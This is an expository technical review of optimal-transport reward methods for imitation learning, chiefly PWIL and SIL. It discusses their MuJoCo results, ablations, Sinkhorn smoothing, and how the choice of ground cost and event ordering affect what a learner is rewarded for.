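### Results on six control tasks

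The main experiments used six tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Reacher involves controlling a small arm. Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid each involve moving a body forward. The expert for each task was an agent trained on the task's real reward with D4PG, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns from stored experience. PWIL's agent was also trained with D4PG, but on the PWIL reward.

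Dadashi and colleagues gave the learner 1, 4 or 11 demonstrations. They kept one pair in every 20, starting at a random point, except on Reacher, whose episodes last only 50 steps. The agents trained for 1 million environment steps, or 2.5 million on Humanoid, with 10 random seeds per setting. Every 10,000 steps, the researchers tested each agent on 10 episodes without exploration noise, using the task's real reward as the score.

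The main competitor was DAC, which used TD3, a relative of D4PG. The comparison came out as follows:

| Task | Final score | Environment steps needed | W1 to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | DAC better | DAC better | DAC better |
| Hopper | PWIL better | similar | PWIL better |
| Walker2d | similar | similar | PWIL better |
| HalfCheetah | PWIL better | DAC better | similar |
| Ant | PWIL better | DAC better | PWIL better |
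| Humanoid | PWIL better | DAC failed to learn | PWIL better |

As Dadashi and colleagues acknowledge, PWIL's lead in the last column is expected because it was trained to reduce a bound on W1. The column still adds information to the scores, since the two measures didn't always improve together. On Walker2d, PWIL came closer to the expert's distribution but didn't score higher, while its higher score on HalfCheetah came with no smaller distance.

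PWIL's most striking result was on Humanoid, where it consistently learned policies with an average score above 7,000 from a single thinned-out demonstration. Other papers had treated the task as solved at 5,000. Dadashi and colleagues say that a score of 5,000 corresponds to standing, while an agent above 7,000 runs. They report that PWIL was the first method to achieve this from one demonstration.

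DAC's original paper did not include Humanoid, and its published settings did poorly there. Dadashi and colleagues therefore tried three values for each of six settings, including the learning rates of the policy and the discriminator, the penalty on steep changes in the discriminator, and the exploration noise. They ran all 729 combinations, each with 11 demonstrations, and only 7 had an average score above 1,000 after 2.5 million steps.

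The search is good evidence that DAC was hard to tune on this task. It is weaker evidence that the discriminator was the cause, because several of the six settings belong to the reinforcement-learning algorithm. PWIL needed tuning too. Its reward has only two constants, but the researchers also searched over two learning rates, the exploration noise and the frequency of updates for D4PG. A full grid of the values they list would have 192 combinations.

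Dadashi and Hussenot recommend PWIL for real robots and other settings where interaction is expensive. DAC often learned in fewer steps, so the argument for PWIL depends on its needing fewer tuning runs. However, some simplified versions of PWIL learned faster than DAC on HalfCheetah and Ant.

### Taking PWIL apart

Dadashi and colleagues tested four such variants, each changing one part of the method and keeping the other settings the same. They did not tune each variant separately, so the tests may overstate how much each part matters.

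In one variant, expert pairs had unlimited capacity and never filled up, so the penalty for each learner step was its distance to the nearest expert pair. This makes the reward depend only on the current state and action, which suits standard algorithms, but it gives the learner no incentive to visit everything the expert visited. If the expert had waited at the depot for one step, a robot could wait there for the whole episode without penalty. Scores fell significantly on Ant, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, three of the six tasks. The paper calls the removal of filled pairs indispensable for recovering expert behaviour, but these results don't support so strong a claim.

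Of all the changes, replacing the standardised distance with plain Euclidean distance had the broadest effect, although the algorithm itself stayed the same. Performance dropped significantly on every task except Hopper. With plain Euclidean distance, coordinates with a large numerical range dominate the choice of the nearest expert pair.

Another variant removed the expert data from the initial replay buffer, the store of past experience from which D4PG learns. Before training, PWIL normally fills this buffer with 50,000 expert entries, made by repeating the demonstrated pairs, and gives each the maximum reward of 5. Scores were lower without these entries, and the drop was significant on Walker2d and Ant. Part of PWIL's performance on these tasks therefore came from prefilling the buffer, which is unrelated to transport plans and is also done in other imitation methods.

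The last variant matched only states, which is necessary when the demonstrations contain no actions. Its buffer had to start empty, because the expert's entries would have needed actions. Dadashi and colleagues report that it learned "non-trivial behaviors" on all six tasks, which is a weaker claim than reaching expert performance.

They also replaced D4PG with two other reinforcement-learning algorithms, TD3 and SAC, and kept the reward the same. Both reached roughly the expert's level on Reacher, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. On Walker2d, some seeds came close to the expert and others did badly. TD3 needed 1,000 expert pairs in the buffer on Reacher, Hopper and Walker2d, and none on the other three tasks. SAC started with no expert data in the buffer and still did well on Ant, so the importance of filling the buffer seems to depend on the algorithm.

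The paper does not list Humanoid among the successes with TD3 or SAC. This complicates the comparison with DAC, which used TD3, because some of DAC's trouble on Humanoid may have come from TD3 rather than from adversarial training. The authors did only minimal tuning of both replacement algorithms, so the weaker results do not show whether TD3 was a cause.

### Opening a door from images

On the six control tasks, the researchers could write down a sensible distance because the simulator reports positions and speeds. No distance is as obvious for images, because most of the pixels can change when the camera or an object moves slightly.

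To test PWIL on images, Dadashi and colleagues used a simulated hand that has to open a door, which appears in a different place in each episode. Humans recorded 25 demonstrations in virtual reality. The researchers used only the images from these recordings, at 84 by 84 pixels, not the actions.

They first trained a network to turn each picture into a list of 32 numbers, using temporal cycle-consistency, a method that lines up videos of the same task. The method takes a frame from one video, finds the most similar frame in another, and then finds the frame in the first video most similar to that one. Training adjusts the network so that this round trip ends at the starting frame. Frames showing the same stage of the task should then have similar lists, even if the door is in a different place. The ground cost was the Euclidean distance between these lists.

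The researchers trained the network on 20 demonstrations and kept 5 for checking. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely, to measure how well the network preserved the order of events. The best network scored 0.98 on the training videos and 0.91 on the others. They finished training it before the agent started learning, so the ground cost stayed fixed while the agent learned. SIL also measures distances in a learned space, but it keeps changing that space to increase the transport cost.

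Opening the door ended the episode, so a positive reward could have encouraged the hand to keep it closed. Dadashi and colleagues dealt with this by treating the open-door state as lasting until the time limit. A demonstrator who opens the door early then has a large share of mass on that state, and the learner can match it only by opening the door early too.

The reward kept α = 5 but used β = 1 and left out the correction for the number of coordinates. SAC was more robust than D4PG on this task, so the researchers used it to train the agents for 1.5 million steps. Across 10 seeds, the agents learned to open the door consistently. The reward depended on the images, but the network that estimated future rewards took the simulator's state and the action as input, so the experiment did not test control from images alone. The paper presents the experiment as a proof of concept and does not compare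 PWIL with other methods on this task.

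## SIL: a Sinkhorn plan with a learned cost

PWIL's greedy plan is quick to compute but can have a far higher transport cost than the optimal plan. SIL instead computes one plan for all of an episode's steps after the episode ends. Finding the optimal plan would require solving a linear program for every episode, so SIL computes a smoothed plan, which takes only a short loop of multiplications. Unlike PWIL, SIL also trains a network adversarially to set the ground cost.

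### Smoothed transport plans

The cheapest plan usually leaves most of the table empty. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, proposed ruling out such concentrated plans by means of their entropy,

$$H(\theta) = -\sum_{i,j}\theta_{ij}\log\theta_{ij},$$

which is high when the mass spreads over many entries. Among all plans with the same row and column sums, the independent plan has the highest entropy. It sets θ_ij = a_i b_j, so every learner point sends mass to every expert point in proportion to the expert point's weight. Its entropy is H(a) + H(b), the sum of the entropies of the two sets of weights. The Sinkhorn distance is the lowest transport cost among plans whose entropy falls short of this maximum by at most β:

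$$W^{\beta} = \min_{\theta:\; H(\theta)\,\ge\, H(a)+H(b)-\beta}\; \sum_{i,j}\theta_{ij}\,c(x_i,y_j).$$

With β = 0, only the independent plan qualifies, and the distance is the average ground cost over all pairs of a learner point and an expert point. A larger β allows more concentrated plans. With n equally weighted points on each side, a one-to-one matching has entropy log n and the independent plan has 2 log n, so the Sinkhorn distance equals the exact transport cost once β reaches log n, which is about 3.9 for 50 points.

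Papagiannis and Li define SIL's distance in this way. To compute such a distance, Cuturi replaced the limit on entropy with a bonus for it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{i,j}\theta_{ij}\,c(x_i,y_j) - \varepsilon H(\theta).$$

For given points and costs, each β corresponds to some ε. Setting the derivative for each entry to zero, with one multiplier for each row condition and one for each column condition, shows that the solution has the form

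$$\theta_{ij} = u_i\, e^{-c(x_i,y_j)/\varepsilon}\, v_j.$$

Only one number per row and one per column remain unknown. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds them by rescaling the rows to their correct sums, then the columns, and repeating. *Computational Optimal Transport* and later works treat this as the standard method. *Greedy stochastic algorithms for entropy-regularized optimal transport problems* (2018) notes that the algorithm's most computationally intensive operation is multiplying a matrix by a vector, which graphics processors do in parallel.

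The example with learner points at 2 and 4 and expert points at 0 and 3 shows the steps. The four costs are 2, 1, 4 and 1, and ε is 1. Each row and column of the plan should add up to 0.5.

| Stage | 2 to 0 | 2 to 3 | 4 to 0 | 4 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values, e to the power −cost | 0.135 | 0.368 | 0.018 | 0.368 |
| After scaling the rows | 0.134 | 0.366 | 0.024 | 0.476 |
| After scaling the columns | 0.425 | 0.217 | 0.075 | 0.283 |
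| After scaling rows and columns again | 0.380 | 0.150 | 0.120 | 0.350 |
| Final plan | 0.366 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.366 |
| Cheapest plan, for comparison | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first row scaling leaves column sums of 0.158 and 0.842. The column scaling then multiplies the first column by 3.16 and the second by 0.59, which corrects the column sums but leaves the first row with a sum of 0.642. Another row and column scaling reduces this sum to 0.530, and further repetitions bring it to 0.5.

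The final plan has a transport cost of 1.77, compared with W1 = 1.5. With ε = 0.2 the cost is 1.51, and as ε grows it approaches 2, the cost of the independent plan.

Cuturi thought the smoothing was useful in itself. In his tests on images of handwritten digits, a classifier based on Sinkhorn distances made fewer errors than one based on exact transport distances. The Sinkhorn distances stayed about 10 per cent above the exact ones even with weak smoothing, but took several orders of magnitude less time to compute.

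Zhu and colleagues recommend setting ε on the scale of typical ground costs. If ε is much smaller, the iterations converge slowly and numerical errors become a problem, while a much larger ε spreads the mass so evenly that the plan loses the geometry of the task.

### The cost of a distribution to itself

Smoothing can make the transport cost from a distribution to itself greater than zero. Leaving everything in place has zero cost, but that plan may have too little entropy. When both sides consist of the points 2 and 4 and ε is 1, the smoothed plan exchanges 12 per cent of the mass between the two points, at a transport cost of 0.24.

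Minimising this cost may therefore move a learner away from a perfect match. Suppose the expert spends two thirds of its time at 0 and one third at 3, and the smoothing is so strong that the plan pairs learner and expert points independently. A learner with the same distribution as the expert has an average distance of 4/3 to the expert's points. A learner that always stays at 0 has an average distance of 1, so it scores better even though it never visits 3.

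The Sinkhorn divergence corrects this by subtracting half of each distribution's cost to itself:

$$S_\varepsilon(\mu,\nu) = W_\varepsilon(\mu,\nu) - \tfrac12 W_\varepsilon(\mu,\mu) - \tfrac12 W_\varepsilon(\nu,\nu).$$

W_ε is the minimum, over transport plans θ, of the transport cost plus ε times the amount by which the plan's entropy H(θ) falls short of H(a) + H(b). In the example, the matching learner now scores 4/3 − 2/3 − 2/3 = 0 and the learner that stays at 0 scores 1 − 0 − 2/3 = 1/3, so the matching learner correctly ranks first again.

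*Learning Generative Models with Sinkhorn Divergences* (2017) introduced this kind of loss to train networks that generate data. According to *Informative GANs via Structured Regularization of Optimal Transport* (2019), the loss approaches the exact transport cost as ε goes to zero. As ε grows, it approaches the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two distributions by the average similarity between their points.

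SIL uses the uncorrected Sinkhorn distance. Zhu and colleagues note that this is common in reinforcement learning, although the uncorrected distance keeps pushing the agent even after the distributions match. Papagiannis and Li list β as an input to their algorithm but don't give its value, so the size of the bias in their experiments is unknown.

### One round of training

SIL repeats the following steps:

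1. The current policy runs in the environment and produces a set of complete episodes.
2. The algorithm pairs each of these episodes with one randomly chosen expert trajectory. This keeps the amount of computation the same however many demonstrations there are, though it also affects what the policy learns to match.
3. For each pair, the cost network fills in the table of ground costs, and Sinkhorn's algorithm computes the plan.
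4. Each step of the learner's episode receives a reward based on its share of the transport cost.
5. The cost network takes one gradient step that increases the average Sinkhorn distance over all the pairs.
6. The policy takes one step with TRPO (trust region policy optimization), using the rewards from the fourth step. TRPO learns from fresh episodes and limits how far a single update can change the policy.

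The reward for the learner's state-action pair x_i is

$$r_i = -\sum_j \theta_{ij}\, c_w(x_i, y_j),$$

where w stands for the weights of the cost network. Adding up these rewards over the episode gives exactly minus the Sinkhorn distance, so a policy that raises its total reward lowers the distance, as long as the cost network stays the same. PWIL's exponential reward has no such exact relation to its transport cost.

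Papagiannis and Li then add 2/L to the reward, where L is the trajectory length, and double the result. They found this helpful on tasks where the agent needs a bonus for staying upright. They give the resulting range as 0 to 4. If each step has a mass of 1/L, that is the range for a whole episode, and a single step can earn at most 4/L. They also divide the rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation.

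The ground cost is the cosine distance between two lists of numbers:

$$c_w(x,y) = 1 - \frac{f_w(x)\cdot f_w(y)}{\lVert f_w(x)\rVert\,\lVert f_w(y)\rVert}.$$

The cost network f_w maps a state-action pair to a vector of 5, 10 or 30 numbers. The cost between two pairs is 0 if their vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles, and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The gradient step increases the transport cost by turning the vectors of learner pairs away from those of the expert pairs that receive their mass.

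This design comes from image generation. Salimans, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced OT-GAN in *Improving GANs Using Optimal Transport*. It compares batches of generated and real images using a Sinkhorn plan and the same learned cosine cost. They had first tried fixed costs such as Euclidean distance, with poor results. They explain that in high dimensions, many bad distributions have a distance from the real one so close to zero that only an enormous sample would reveal the difference. A cost that adapts to the generator's current output can pick out its remaining flaws.

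SIL differs from OT-GAN in two ways relevant to its stability. OT-GAN removes the bias by subtracting the transport costs between two batches of real images and between two batches of generated images, and SIL omits these terms. OT-GAN also updates its generator more often than its cost network, while SIL updates its policy and cost network once each per iteration. Without the more frequent generator updates, OT-GAN's cost network might assign zero cost to moves between two different kinds of image, and the generator could then produce the wrong kind without penalty.

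### What the network contributes to the distance

In terms of occupancy measures, SIL's objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{w}\; W^{\beta}(\rho_\pi,\rho_{\pi_E})_{c_w},$$

and the Sinkhorn distance itself contains a minimisation over plans. Papagiannis and Li also derive this objective from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. They remark that the adversarial part of SIL is not part of the procedure that approximates the distance, as it is in GAIL and WAIL.

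The remark is correct for any fixed setting of the network's weights. Even a half-trained network in SIL defines a ground cost, and the iterations find the Sinkhorn distance for that cost as accurately as desired, whereas a half-trained network in WAIL may give a value far below W1.

Salimans and colleagues tested how useful this property is in practice with OT-GAN. They trained generators to reproduce eight clusters of points arranged in a circle, froze the networks that judged the output after 15,000 iterations, and trained the generators for another 25,000. OT-GAN's generator still covered all eight clusters, while one trained with an ordinary GAN loss collapsed to three. But OT-GAN's loss includes corrections that SIL omits, so the result may not apply to SIL.

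The remark is less convincing for the whole objective, which includes a maximum over w. The current network gives only a lower bound on that maximum, just as WAIL's network gives only a lower bound on W1. *Sinkhorn Natural Gradient for Generative Models* (2020) writes both kinds of training as a single maximisation over an adversarial variable, which can be either a discriminator or a ground cost.

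Training the network to its optimum could remove the benefit of optimal transport. Suppose the learner and the expert share no state-action pairs, and the network is flexible enough to map all learner pairs to one vector and all expert pairs to the opposite vector. Every pairwise cost is then 2, so every plan has the same total cost and every step earns the same reward, however far the learner is from the expert. GAIL's discriminator saturates in the same way. WAIL's Lipschitz penalty discourages abrupt changes between nearby pairs, but SIL's cosine cost has no comparable limit. SIL therefore depends on its small network and single gradient steps to keep the costs informative.

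The changing cost also makes the training distance unsuitable for measuring progress, because a lower value in a later iteration could reflect a better policy or only a change in the cost. For evaluation, Papagiannis and Li replaced the network with a fixed cosine distance between the state-action pairs themselves.

### Results on five control tasks

The experiments used Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid in MuJoCo. Papagiannis and Li trained the experts with TRPO and gave the learners 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations (at least 8 on Humanoid), keeping every twentieth step. SIL, GAIL and AIRL trained for 250 iterations of about 50,000 environment steps each, or about 12.5 million steps in total. On Humanoid they trained for 350 iterations, or about 17.5 million steps. By comparison, PWIL's agents trained for 1 million steps on most tasks and 2.5 million on Humanoid.

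For each experiment, the researchers tried six learning rates and three output sizes for SIL's cost network and reported the best result. They describe no such search for GAIL or AIRL, so the comparison may favour SIL. On HalfCheetah, however, they gave GAIL and AIRL a head start by initialising their policies with behavioural cloning.

Each table cell gives the average return on the task's real reward, followed by the Sinkhorn distance to the expert under the fixed cosine cost. Higher returns and lower distances are better.

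| Task and expert's return | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 3,355 | 2 | 391; 0.467 | 3,341; 0.098 | 3,353; 0.069 | 3,377; 0.073 |
| | 32 | 2,331; 0.157 | 3,334; 0.071 | 3,362; 0.072 | 3,327; 0.089 |
| HalfCheetah, 4,727 | 2 | −61; 1.043 | 765; 0.940 | 4,468; 0.577 | 4,665; 0.546 |
| | 32 | 3,599; 0.717 | 4,661; 0.695 | 4,633; 0.699 | 4,796; 0.685 |
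| Walker2d, 3,496 | 2 | 592; 0.474 | 3,509; 0.067 | 3,498; 0.034 | 3,566; 0.080 |
| | 32 | 1,805; 0.196 | 3,428; 0.052 | 3,495; 0.042 | 3,203; 0.147 |
| Ant, 5,063 | 2 | 845; 0.843 | 3,444; 0.344 | 5,191; 0.164 | 4,982; 0.158 |
| | 32 | 2,197; 0.452 | 5,010; 0.176 | 5,013; 0.172 | 4,581; 0.173 |
| Humanoid, 6,303 | 8 | 1,462; 0.336 | 1,249; 0.386 | 3,897; 1.015 | 4,456; 0.379 |
| | 16 | 2,101; 0.290 | 496; 0.428 | 4,396; 1.034 | 6,380; 0.182 |
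| | 32 | 4,808; 0.182 | 6,253; 0.162 | 1,885; 1.026 | 5,593; 0.250 |

Across the 23 combinations of task and dataset size, AIRL had the highest return in 10, SIL in 8 and GAIL in 5. Many of the margins were tiny. On Ant with 8 demonstrations, for instance, SIL led GAIL by less than one point, with both returns at about 5,100. By Sinkhorn distance, AIRL was best in 10 combinations, SIL in 9, GAIL in 3 and cloning in 1. SIL did well by this measure on HalfCheetah and Ant, while AIRL came closest to the expert in every Walker2d setting and most Hopper settings.

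SIL's clearest success was on Humanoid with 16 demonstrations, where it slightly exceeded the expert and no other method came within 1,900 points. It also had the best average with 8 demonstrations, but its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2,708.

More demonstrations did not reliably improve SIL's return. When the number rose from 16 to 32, its return fell from 3,558 to 3,203 on Walker2d, from 4,935 to 4,581 on Ant, and from 6,380 to 5,593 on Humanoid. GAIL's return also fell on Humanoid between 8 and 16 demonstrations. Papagiannis and Li acknowledge that training was unstable on Humanoid with 32 trajectories and on Walker2d with 2, and suggest that more tuning might fix this. The results support their description of SIL as competitive with the adversarial baselines, but don't show that the Sinkhorn plan removed the instability of adversarial training.

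### Training with a fixed cost

To test how much the cost network mattered, Papagiannis and Li retrained SIL with the fixed cosine distance as its ground cost. The reward still came from a Sinkhorn plan, but the training was not adversarial. The cells again give the return and the Sinkhorn distance.

| Task | Demonstrations | Learned cost | Fixed cosine cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 | 3,376.70; 0.073 | 264.72; 0.036 |
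| | 8 | 3,335; 0.071 | 521; 0.552 |
| | 32 | 3,327; 0.089 | 9; 0.777 |
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 4,665; 0.546 | −1,644; 0.670 |
| | 8 | 4,819; 0.700 | −845; 0.841 |
| | 32 | 4,796; 0.685 | −1,221; 0.424 |
| Walker2d | 2 | 3,566; 0.080 | 61; 0.538 |
| | 8 | 3,420; 0.063 | −2; 0.487 |
| | 32 | 3,203; 0.147 | −11; 0.466 |
| Ant | 2 | 4,982; 0.158 | 1,482; 0.398 |
| | 8 | 5,113; 0.155 | 608; 0.419 |
| | 32 | 4,581; 0.173 | 114; 0.424 |
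| Humanoid | 8 | 4,456; 0.379 | 448; 0.760 |
| | 16 | 6,380; 0.182 | 505; 0.789 |
| | 32 | 5,593; 0.250 | 335; 0.835 |

Training was steadier without the cost network, but the policies were poor on every task. Papagiannis and Li conclude that training it was crucial to SIL. In 13 of the 15 comparisons, the fixed-cost policy also ended farther from the expert, even though its training and evaluation used the same cosine cost.

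Hopper with 2 demonstrations is one of the exceptions. The fixed-cost policy earned only 8 per cent as much reward as the learned-cost policy, even though its Sinkhorn distance was half as large and lower than that of any method in the main Hopper results. HalfCheetah with 32 demonstrations shows the same pattern, but its distance and standard deviation are identical to those for Ant with 32 demonstrations, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

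Papagiannis and Li do not explain the Hopper result, but an early fall is one possible cause. The Sinkhorn distance gives every episode a total mass of 1, whatever its length. If an expert repeats the same stride 100 times and a learner copies 8 strides before falling, their episode distributions are almost the same, but the learner collects only about 8 per cent of the expert's return because the return is a sum over time steps.

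The cosine cost could also miss a difference in movement. It compares the direction of two vectors and ignores their magnitude, so (1, 2) and (2, 4) are at distance zero. A robot whose state and action values are all half the expert's would count as a perfect match, although it moves half as fast. The result might also be due to chance in a few training runs, since the distance with 8 or 32 demonstrations was far higher.

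The Humanoid results suggest the same problem, independently of the ablation. With 16 demonstrations, AIRL had a larger Sinkhorn distance than GAIL (1.034 versus 0.428) but a much higher return (4,396 versus 496). With 8 demonstrations, cloning came closest to the expert but earned about a third of SIL's return. Papagiannis and Li had argued that a similarity measure such as the Sinkhorn distance can be a more reliable way to judge imitation than reward, because the aim is to match state-action distributions.

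That argument works only if a small measured distance means that the distributions match in ways that matter for the task. The exact W1 bound on the learner's shortfall in reward does not help here, because the cosine distance is not a metric and pairs at cosine distance zero can differ in forward speed, which these tasks reward. A per-step bound is also not very informative about an agent whose episodes end early. A low Sinkhorn distance is therefore weak evidence of good imitation without support from the return or episode length.

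### Why a fixed cost worked for PWIL

PWIL also uses a fixed ground cost and reached expert-level scores on several of the same tasks. The two methods differ in many other ways, so the ablation cannot show which difference was responsible.

| | SIL with a fixed cost | PWIL |
|---|---|---|
| Ground cost | cosine distance | Euclidean distance, standardised by the expert's data |
| Plan | smoothed, for the whole episode | greedy, step by step |
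| Expert data for one episode | one random trajectory | pooled demonstrations |
| Reward | linear in the cost, plus a constant | exponential in the cost |
| Reinforcement learning | TRPO, on fresh episodes | D4PG, on stored experience |
| Expert pairs in the stored experience | none | 50,000 before training |

Papagiannis and Li attribute the difficulty to the reward's dependence on the whole trajectory. The same state-action pair can earn very different rewards in two episodes because the plan sends its mass to different places. This may well make learning harder, but it cannot be the full explanation, because PWIL works even though its reward depends on the earlier part of the episode. Learning the cost also does not remove the dependence, since SIL still computes a plan for the whole trajectory.

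The concern that Salimans and colleagues raised in image generation, that a bad distribution can have a distance close to zero, does not explain most of the results. Hopper with 2 demonstrations may be such a case, but most of the fixed-cost policies ended with distances between 0.4 and 0.85. TRPO evidently failed to reduce the distance, which suggests a problem with the learning signal or the learning algorithm rather than with the minimum of the objective.

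Tests by Dadashi and colleagues suggest which differences may matter. PWIL did worse on most tasks without its standardised distance, so a fixed cost can fail because it weights the coordinates badly. Papagiannis and Li normalised the observations but used a cosine cost, which ignores magnitude. Adding expert pairs to the stored experience also helped PWIL on some tasks. Every reinforcement-learning algorithm that worked with PWIL reuses stored experience, whereas TRPO does not.

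The shape of the reward may also matter. PWIL's exponential reward falls most steeply close to the expert, so a small improvement there raises the reward much more than an equal improvement far away. SIL's reward is linear in the cost, so a given reduction in cost raises it by the same amount at any distance from the expert. Rescaling by the standard deviation changes the slope but keeps the reward linear.

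Later work makes it unlikely that the fixed cosine cost or the Sinkhorn plan alone prevented learning. According to Zhu and colleagues, a 2023 method called Optimal Transport Reward labeling (OTR) combines both with an exponential reward, trains on stored data, and gives more robust results than competing methods. *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport* reports near-expert performance on every task tested, using a single trajectory without actions. Running SIL with PWIL's standardised distance, and separately with PWIL's exponential reward, would show whether either change is enough for TRPO to learn from a fixed cost.

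## Choosing the ground cost, and later transport-based rewards

The ground cost determines which learner and expert points count as similar, and so which points the plan pairs and which behaviour is rewarded. PWIL uses a fixed, hand-designed cost, while SIL learns its cost adversarially. Later methods use other costs and restrict the plan to preserve the order of events. Some also apply transport rewards to recorded data, or to simulators that supply gradients.

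### Units and irrelevant coordinates

Suppose a state consists of a robot's position and one joint angle. The learner visits (0 m, 0 rad) and (2 m, 1 rad), and the expert visits (0 m, 1 rad) and (2 m, 0 rad), each with weight 1/2. The plan can pair points that share a position, which then differ by 1 radian, or points that share an angle, which then differ by 2 metres.

| Units | Cost of pairing equal positions | Cost of pairing equal angles | Best plan |
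|---|---|---|---|
| metres and radians | 1 | 2 | equal positions |
| metres and degrees | 57.3 | 2 | equal angles |
| standard deviations of the expert's data | 2 | 2 | tie |

Changing the unit of one coordinate reverses the best plan. The agent lowers its cost by turning the joint under the first plan and by moving 2 metres under the second.

Standardising the coordinates, which PWIL needed on five of its six tasks, makes the plan independent of units. But it also treats every coordinate as equally important, which is why the last row is a tie. Deciding whether position or angle matters more requires knowledge of the task. Standardisation also magnifies deviations in coordinates that the expert barely changes. If the expert holds a joint steady to within 0.001 radians, a harmless deviation of 0.01 radians counts as ten standard deviations.

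Irrelevant coordinates cause a different problem. Suppose a state has 50 of them, and their values vary independently in the learner's and expert's data with a standard deviation of 1. Each adds 2 to the squared distance on average, so two states are typically about 10 apart. A difference of one standard deviation in a relevant coordinate raises this distance only to about 10.05. The transport plan then depends mostly on chance similarities in the irrelevant ones. In images, thousands of pixels can have this effect.

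Zhu and colleagues recommend using distances that reflect the task or the physics where available. In navigation, for example, measuring distance by the shortest walkable route correctly places two points on opposite sides of a wall far apart, even if the straight line between them is short.

### Cosine distance and learned costs

Cosine distance doesn't require choosing an overall scale, but it depends on where the origin is. The states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine distance of 0.02. If preprocessing subtracts their mean, they become (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are at the maximum distance of 2. Two papers that report a cosine cost may therefore use very different costs if they preprocess states differently.

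For images, methods usually measure distances between the outputs of a pretrained network, as in PWIL's door-opening experiment. In *FOCUS*, Cândido Ramos, Blondé and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent example, Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning (LWAIL, 2026). LWAIL first trains a network on states from random movement, so that distances between its outputs reflect the environment's dynamics. In their experiments, this stage used about 10,000 random transitions. LWAIL then freezes the network and adversarially trains a Wasserstein test function on its outputs to provide the reward, much as WAIL does on the original state-action pairs. In SIL, by contrast, the adversarial network defines the ground cost.

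A frozen network cannot distinguish states that it learned to represent alike in earlier training, and random movement may never reach the states an expert usually visits. SIL's cost network can adapt to such differences, but this makes the reward less stable.

| Ground cost | Example | During policy training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| standardised Euclidean | PWIL | fixed | counts every coordinate equally, relevant or not |
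| cosine | SIL's ablation | fixed | ignores magnitude and depends on the origin |
| pretrained embedding | PWIL's door task, LWAIL | fixed | misses what the earlier training ignored |
| adversarially learned | SIL | changes | can saturate, and gives no stable measure of progress |

None of these costs works directly if the learner and expert have different bodies or sensors, because their states have no coordinates in common. Gromov-Wasserstein Imitation Learning (GWIL) compares distances within the expert's data to distances within the learner's, and looks for a transport plan that matches points far apart in one to points far apart in the other. Distances alone leave some ambiguity. For example, three evenly spaced states on a line have the same pairwise distances when their order is reversed, so the method cannot distinguish one end of the line from the other.

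### Events in the wrong order

PWIL and SIL can fail to capture the direction of a movement even when learner and expert share the same coordinates. If an expert walks through positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 and a learner walks through 3, 2, 1 and 0, both episodes contain the same states. A transport plan based on states alone matches each state with itself at zero cost, so the learner earns the maximum reward at every step while walking the wrong way.

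Including actions solves this case because, in the same state, the expert steps right and the learner steps left. OOPS, the method in *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport*, compares pairs of consecutive states, which separates the two directions without the expert's actions.

Neither change captures the order of events more than one step apart. Suppose a hall H leads to two rooms, K and D. The expert's route is H, K, H, D, H, and the learner's is H, D, H, K, H. Both routes contain the same transitions and the same actions, so the distance is still zero. This does no harm if the task's reward depends only on the current state and action, since both routes get the same total reward. But the learner might be a robot that has to fetch a key from K before it can open a door in D. If its camera doesn't show whether it has the key, its route still gets a perfect imitation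 score even though it fails the task.

*Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (2024) introduced TemporalOT to deal with two problems: cosine costs between single frames can be noisy, and ordinary plans ignore temporal order. TemporalOT uses a fixed network to encode each camera image. If c(i, j) is the cosine distance between the encodings of learner frame i and expert frame j, the cost of matching these frames is the average over a window of k_c frames:

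$$\frac{c(i,j) + c(i+1,\,j+1) + \cdots + c(i+k_c-1,\,j+k_c-1)}{k_c}$$

TemporalOT assigns a high cost to two frames that look alike if the frames after them differ. It also sets entry (i, j) of the transport plan to zero whenever i and j are more than k_m steps apart, and runs Sinkhorn's algorithm on the remaining entries.

In the two-room example, suppose that any two different places are at distance 1 and that the window contains one frame. The learner reaches D at its second step and the expert at its fourth. With k_m = 1, the plan cannot match their visits to D or their visits to K. Two of the five steps then each have a ground cost of 1, so the transport distance is 0.4. With k_m = 2, both matches become possible and the transport distance returns to zero.

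A narrow band also requires the learner to keep the expert's pace. If the robot starts three steps late and k_m is 2, it cannot match any event with the corresponding one in the expert's demonstration. Zhu and colleagues report that intermediate values of k_m and k_c reduced false matches in their experiments while allowing modest differences in speed.

ORCA (2025) was designed for a single demonstration video whose timing differs from the learner's. Cândido Ramos and colleagues explain that it rewards covering the demonstration's frames in order. A slow robot that visits K and then D therefore succeeds, but a robot that visits D first fails even if its timing closely follows the expert's. Aligned Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport (AILOT) instead changes the cost to compare both the current state and the state a fixed number of steps later, using a learned representation of where the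 agent is heading.

Mixing frames from different moments can also give a reward the wrong target. *Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers rewards that average the expert frames matched to a learner's frame and penalise the distance from that average. In a walking cycle, a leg might be at angle −a in one matched frame and at a in another. The average is 0, so the reward is highest for a leg that does not swing. PWIL and SIL average the costs rather than the poses, but this does not fully solve the problem. If a plan divides a step's mass equally between the two poses, the average absolute distance is a at every angle between them, so the reward does not favour any of those angles.

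Zou and colleagues compare histories of ten frames and use a transport plan to train a network that scores them. They tested the method on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot walked at 0.727 metres per second when episodes began in poses from the demonstration, and at 0.338 metres per second when they began from a fixed standing pose. From the standing pose, it fell 129 times in 1,024 test episodes, while a version that wasn't trained along the paths from learner to expert fell 243 times. All these results come from one training seed.

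### Labelling recorded data

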